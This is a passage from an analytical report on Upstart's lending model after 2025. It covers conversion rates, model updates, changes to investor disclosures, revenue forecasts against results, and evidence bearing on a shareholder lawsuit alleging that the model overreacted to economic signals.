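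Conversion has moved less since the promise. In the four quarters to September 2025, it started at 18.0% and ranged from about 17.4% to 21.0%. In the next three quarters, it stayed between about 18.6% and 19.7%. The standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, fell from about 1.6 points to 0.6. But with only seven quarters of data, a drop this large would occur about one time in nine even if the underlying variability had not changed, according to a standard statistical test.

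The largest earlier change in the conversion rate was a gain of about 3.6 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025, when Upstart launched Model 22. The season may also affect conversion, which was lowest in the first quarter of both years. Upstart says tax refunds reduce people's need to borrow in that quarter.

Quarterly averages also smooth out much of the monthly movement that Gu promised to reduce. Suppose noise typically moves conversion by one point, independently each month. A three-month average would then typically move by 1/√3, or about 0.58 points. If Upstart halved the monthly noise, it would fully keep its promise, but the published quarterly rate would be steadier by only about 0.29 points, and a change in marketing could easily outweigh that.

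A better test is whether conversion still falls when the index rises. The index rose by almost 0.2 in the summer of 2025, and conversion fell. It rose by roughly 0.1 in the first half of 2026, but conversion went up in the second quarter. A less responsive model, the season, or a better model could each produce that result.

The last quarter of 2025 is harder to explain, because the index fell but conversion stayed at about 19.4%. If the model's response to the index was the dominant cause of the summer's drop, as Girouard said, conversion should have partly recovered. Upstart may have relaxed its lending slowly, as Datta had suggested it would, or other causes of the drop may have persisted. Upstart also changed how it calculates the index in February 2026, and the new method may account for part of the apparent fall. The published figures are compatible with Gu's promise, but they are weak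 evidence that Upstart kept it.

### Products, prices and marketing

Upstart attributes the decline in conversion from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 mainly to lending to a wider range of borrowers and to a more accurate underwriting model. The second reason is surprising because Upstart had told investors in its AI Day slides that accuracy drives more approvals. A more accurate model approves some borrowers who are likely to repay but were rejected by the previous model, and rejects some who are likely to default but were approved, so total approvals rise only if the first group is larger.

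Upstart's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that loans outside its unsecured lending business, mostly for cars and homes, grew from 6,176 in the second quarter of 2025 to 22,823 a year later. They were only 4% of all loans, but they could have a larger effect on conversion if few of the people who request them end up borrowing. For example, if unsecured requests converted at a steady 22% and the others at a steady 6%, the change in mix alone would explain the entire fall in the conversion rate from 21.0% to 19.7%. Upstart does not publish separate rates, so this calculation shows only that this explanation is possible.

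Upstart also spent 68% more on acquiring borrowers than a year earlier, while rate requests rose by about 60%. The extra marketing may have lowered conversion again. Lower fees tend to raise conversion because they make loans cheaper. Platform and referral fees fell from about 7.2 cents per dollar lent to 6.7 cents, partly because car and home loans carry lower fees. Upstart had also decided to charge some customers less at first, hoping to earn more from them over time.

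### Later versions of the model

Upstart launched two major updates, Model 24 and Model 25, in the last quarter of 2025. In the *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Gu said that Model 25 could learn from people who had applied through Upstart but never borrowed through it. Upstart matched their applications to similar loans they had taken elsewhere.

This addresses a common problem in lending. If a lender's model wrongly rates a group as too risky, the lender rejects its applicants and never collects the repayment data that would correct the mistake. Loans from other lenders can supply some of that data, but people who borrow elsewhere may differ from those who do not, and their loans may have different terms.

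Gu said the two updates had raised Upstart's accuracy advantage over its textbook model by about one percentage point, to 172.2%, on loans that Upstart had already observed. On the error scale that Gu later described, one point equals a reduction in error of only about 0.05 percentage points. Gu said the gain was more than 100 times as large on loans that Upstart had not won. If he was using the same scale, that would be a reduction of nearly 5 percentage points, but investors had even less information to check this claim than to check the 172.2% figure.

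Neither figure measures whether the model reacts to the economy by the right amount. In their prepared remarks on the February call, Girouard and Gu did not mention the previous summer's overreaction. Gu stressed that better risk separation and more automation would produce growth over several years "regardless of how macro moves in the short-run". This was quite different from the emphasis on fast reactions in the spring of 2025.

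In its latest quarterly report, Upstart describes risk separation as the foundation of its technology and macroeconomic calibration as one of several layers added to it. That description fits Gu's claim that the summer's problem was separate from Model 22's ability to rank borrowers. But Upstart wrote the description after Dunn sued, and it does not show how the two parts worked together in July 2025.

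### Changes in what Upstart tells investors

Upstart's short warning about its models hardly changed. In its results releases of November 2025 and August 2026, the company used the same words to warn that its credit models might not properly reflect the economy's effect on borrowers. From February 2026, it added that its forecasts depended on assumptions about the economy, loan performance, funding and competition. This addition made the warning more specific but did not mention that a model might overreact.

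The longer risk factors in Upstart's quarterly report for the second quarter of 2026 warn that errors in its models could lead to higher losses, weaker demand and fewer loans, which covers excessive caution as well as excessive leniency. Upstart also says that more accurate models may not increase approvals, and that changes in default patterns have reduced approvals in the past. But its example of poor predictions is a set of older loans that it expects to earn less than their target returns, rather than the summer of 2025.

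The report also warns that Upstart may revise past UMI readings and that the index is not meant to predict the company's results. The published index is therefore a poor substitute for telling investors directly that the model has tightened.

Upstart also changed which figures it publishes. In February 2026 it stopped issuing quarterly guidance and began publishing its lending volume every month. Investors can now see a slowdown sooner, but they cannot tell from volume alone whether the model became stricter or fewer people applied. Upstart plans to stop reporting its conversion rate, starting with its results for the first quarter of 2027, saying the rate no longer meaningfully reflects its performance. That argument is reasonable given the growing mix of products, but without separate approval rates, outsiders will have even less evidence about whether Gu kept his promise.

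### The final revenue for 2025

Upstart finished 2025 with revenue above its May and November forecasts but below the August forecast that Dunn challenges.

| | May forecast | August forecast | November forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1.01 billion | $1.055 billion | $1.035 billion | $1.044 billion |
| Revenue from fees | $920 million | $990 million | $946 million | $950 million |
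| Net interest income | $90 million | $65 million | $89 million | $94 million |

Total revenue missed the August forecast by about 1%, and fees missed it by 4%. The entire shortfall in fees came in the second half of the year. Upstart earned about $524 million in fees from July to December, almost exactly the $525 million that its May guidance had implied. It had raised its second-half forecast by $39 million in August but earned none of that increase. Full-year fees beat the May forecast only because the second quarter was so strong.

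On the February call, Datta compared the results with the guidance from a year earlier and said that 2025 had "landed right on schedule". That was fair by the February 2025 forecast, but his comparison left out that Upstart had raised its forecast in August and cut it in November. Fourth-quarter fees were $265 million, slightly above the November forecast. Upstart credited its recent models for this, although conversion had not risen.

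### Results in 2026

Upstart began 2026 expecting revenue of about $1.4 billion, assuming that interest rates did not change and the UMI stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. It repeated that forecast in August, after reporting second-quarter revenue of $364.7 million. StockStory's *The 5 Most Interesting Analyst Questions From Upstart’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Upstart's core personal lending rose 27% in the second quarter from the first.

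On 3 November Upstart cut the forecast to $1.35 billion, even though third-quarter revenue of $370.5 million beat analysts' expectations. "Macro is putting pressure on our near-term outlook," Gu said, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
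| First | $308 million | 44% | $3.45 billion |
| Second | $364.7 million | 42% | $4.23 billion |
| Third | $370.5 million | 34% | $4.12 billion |
| Fourth, implied by November forecast | about $307 million | about 4% | |

The first three quarters were already over, so the whole cut fell on the fourth. Meeting the old full-year forecast would have required about $357 million in that quarter, and the new forecast required about 14% less. The full-year cut was 3.6%, larger than the 1.9% cut in November 2025.

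A bad economy can reduce revenue even if the model is accurate. But the index was 1.53 in November, only slightly above the 1.50 Upstart reported for the end of June. That rise increases expected defaults by 2%, which seems too little to explain a 14% cut in a quarter's revenue. Upstart may have expected conditions to worsen further, or investors may have demanded higher returns on its loans. The model may also still be quite sensitive to economic signals, but a revenue forecast is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

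### New leadership and a lower share price

Gu became chief executive on 1 May 2026, and Girouard became executive chairman. Upstart had announced the change in February, two months before Dunn sued. Girouard said they had discussed it for more than five years and had planned it for around his 60th birthday.

According to Earnings Feed's *UPST* (2026), the shares closed at $22.14 on 5 November 2026, less than half their price just before the November 2025 results. Ehsan reported that Gu and Girouard both bought shares in late 2026. Their purchases suggest some confidence in the company's future but provide little evidence about its past statements.

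### What later evidence can show

Loans made in summer 2025 are the best later evidence of whether the model overreacted. If it overestimated defaults, those loans should earn more than their target returns. Upstart expects personal loans from every quarter between early 2025 and early 2026 to earn roughly their target returns, which is some evidence against a large and lasting overestimate.

But a moderate error could be hard to see. Suppose a model predicts that defaults will cost 8% a year when the true cost is about 7%. The prediction is 14% too high, and the loans earn about one percentage point more than planned. That gap might still count as in line with the target, especially if the model was too strict for only part of the quarter. The forecasts also come from Upstart, and many of the loans have years left to run.

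The repayment records of refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere could provide better evidence. If they repaid more reliably than the model had predicted, the refusals were probably too strict. Upstart used this kind of outside data to train Model 25, so it may be able to make the comparison. It could also run the old and new calibration methods on the payment data from July 2025 and measure how much each would have tightened lending.

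Such tests could support Dunn's allegation that the model overreacted, but they would not show what executives knew on 5 August 2025, because a test completed in 2026 uses repayments that nobody had seen when Datta presented the forecast. The $39 million shortfall does not show what they knew either, because it would have been the same whether executives believed the forecast or knew it was too high.

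Upstart again stood by its annual forecast in August 2026 and cut it in November, which suggests that it has trouble predicting the autumn. This slightly supports the view that its earlier forecast was an honest mistake, but it doesn't rule out that Upstart misled investors then.

Upstart's improvements to its calibration also have limited use as evidence of fault. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove culpable conduct or a defect, partly because allowing this would discourage companies from fixing problems. Courts may admit evidence of the fix for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness.
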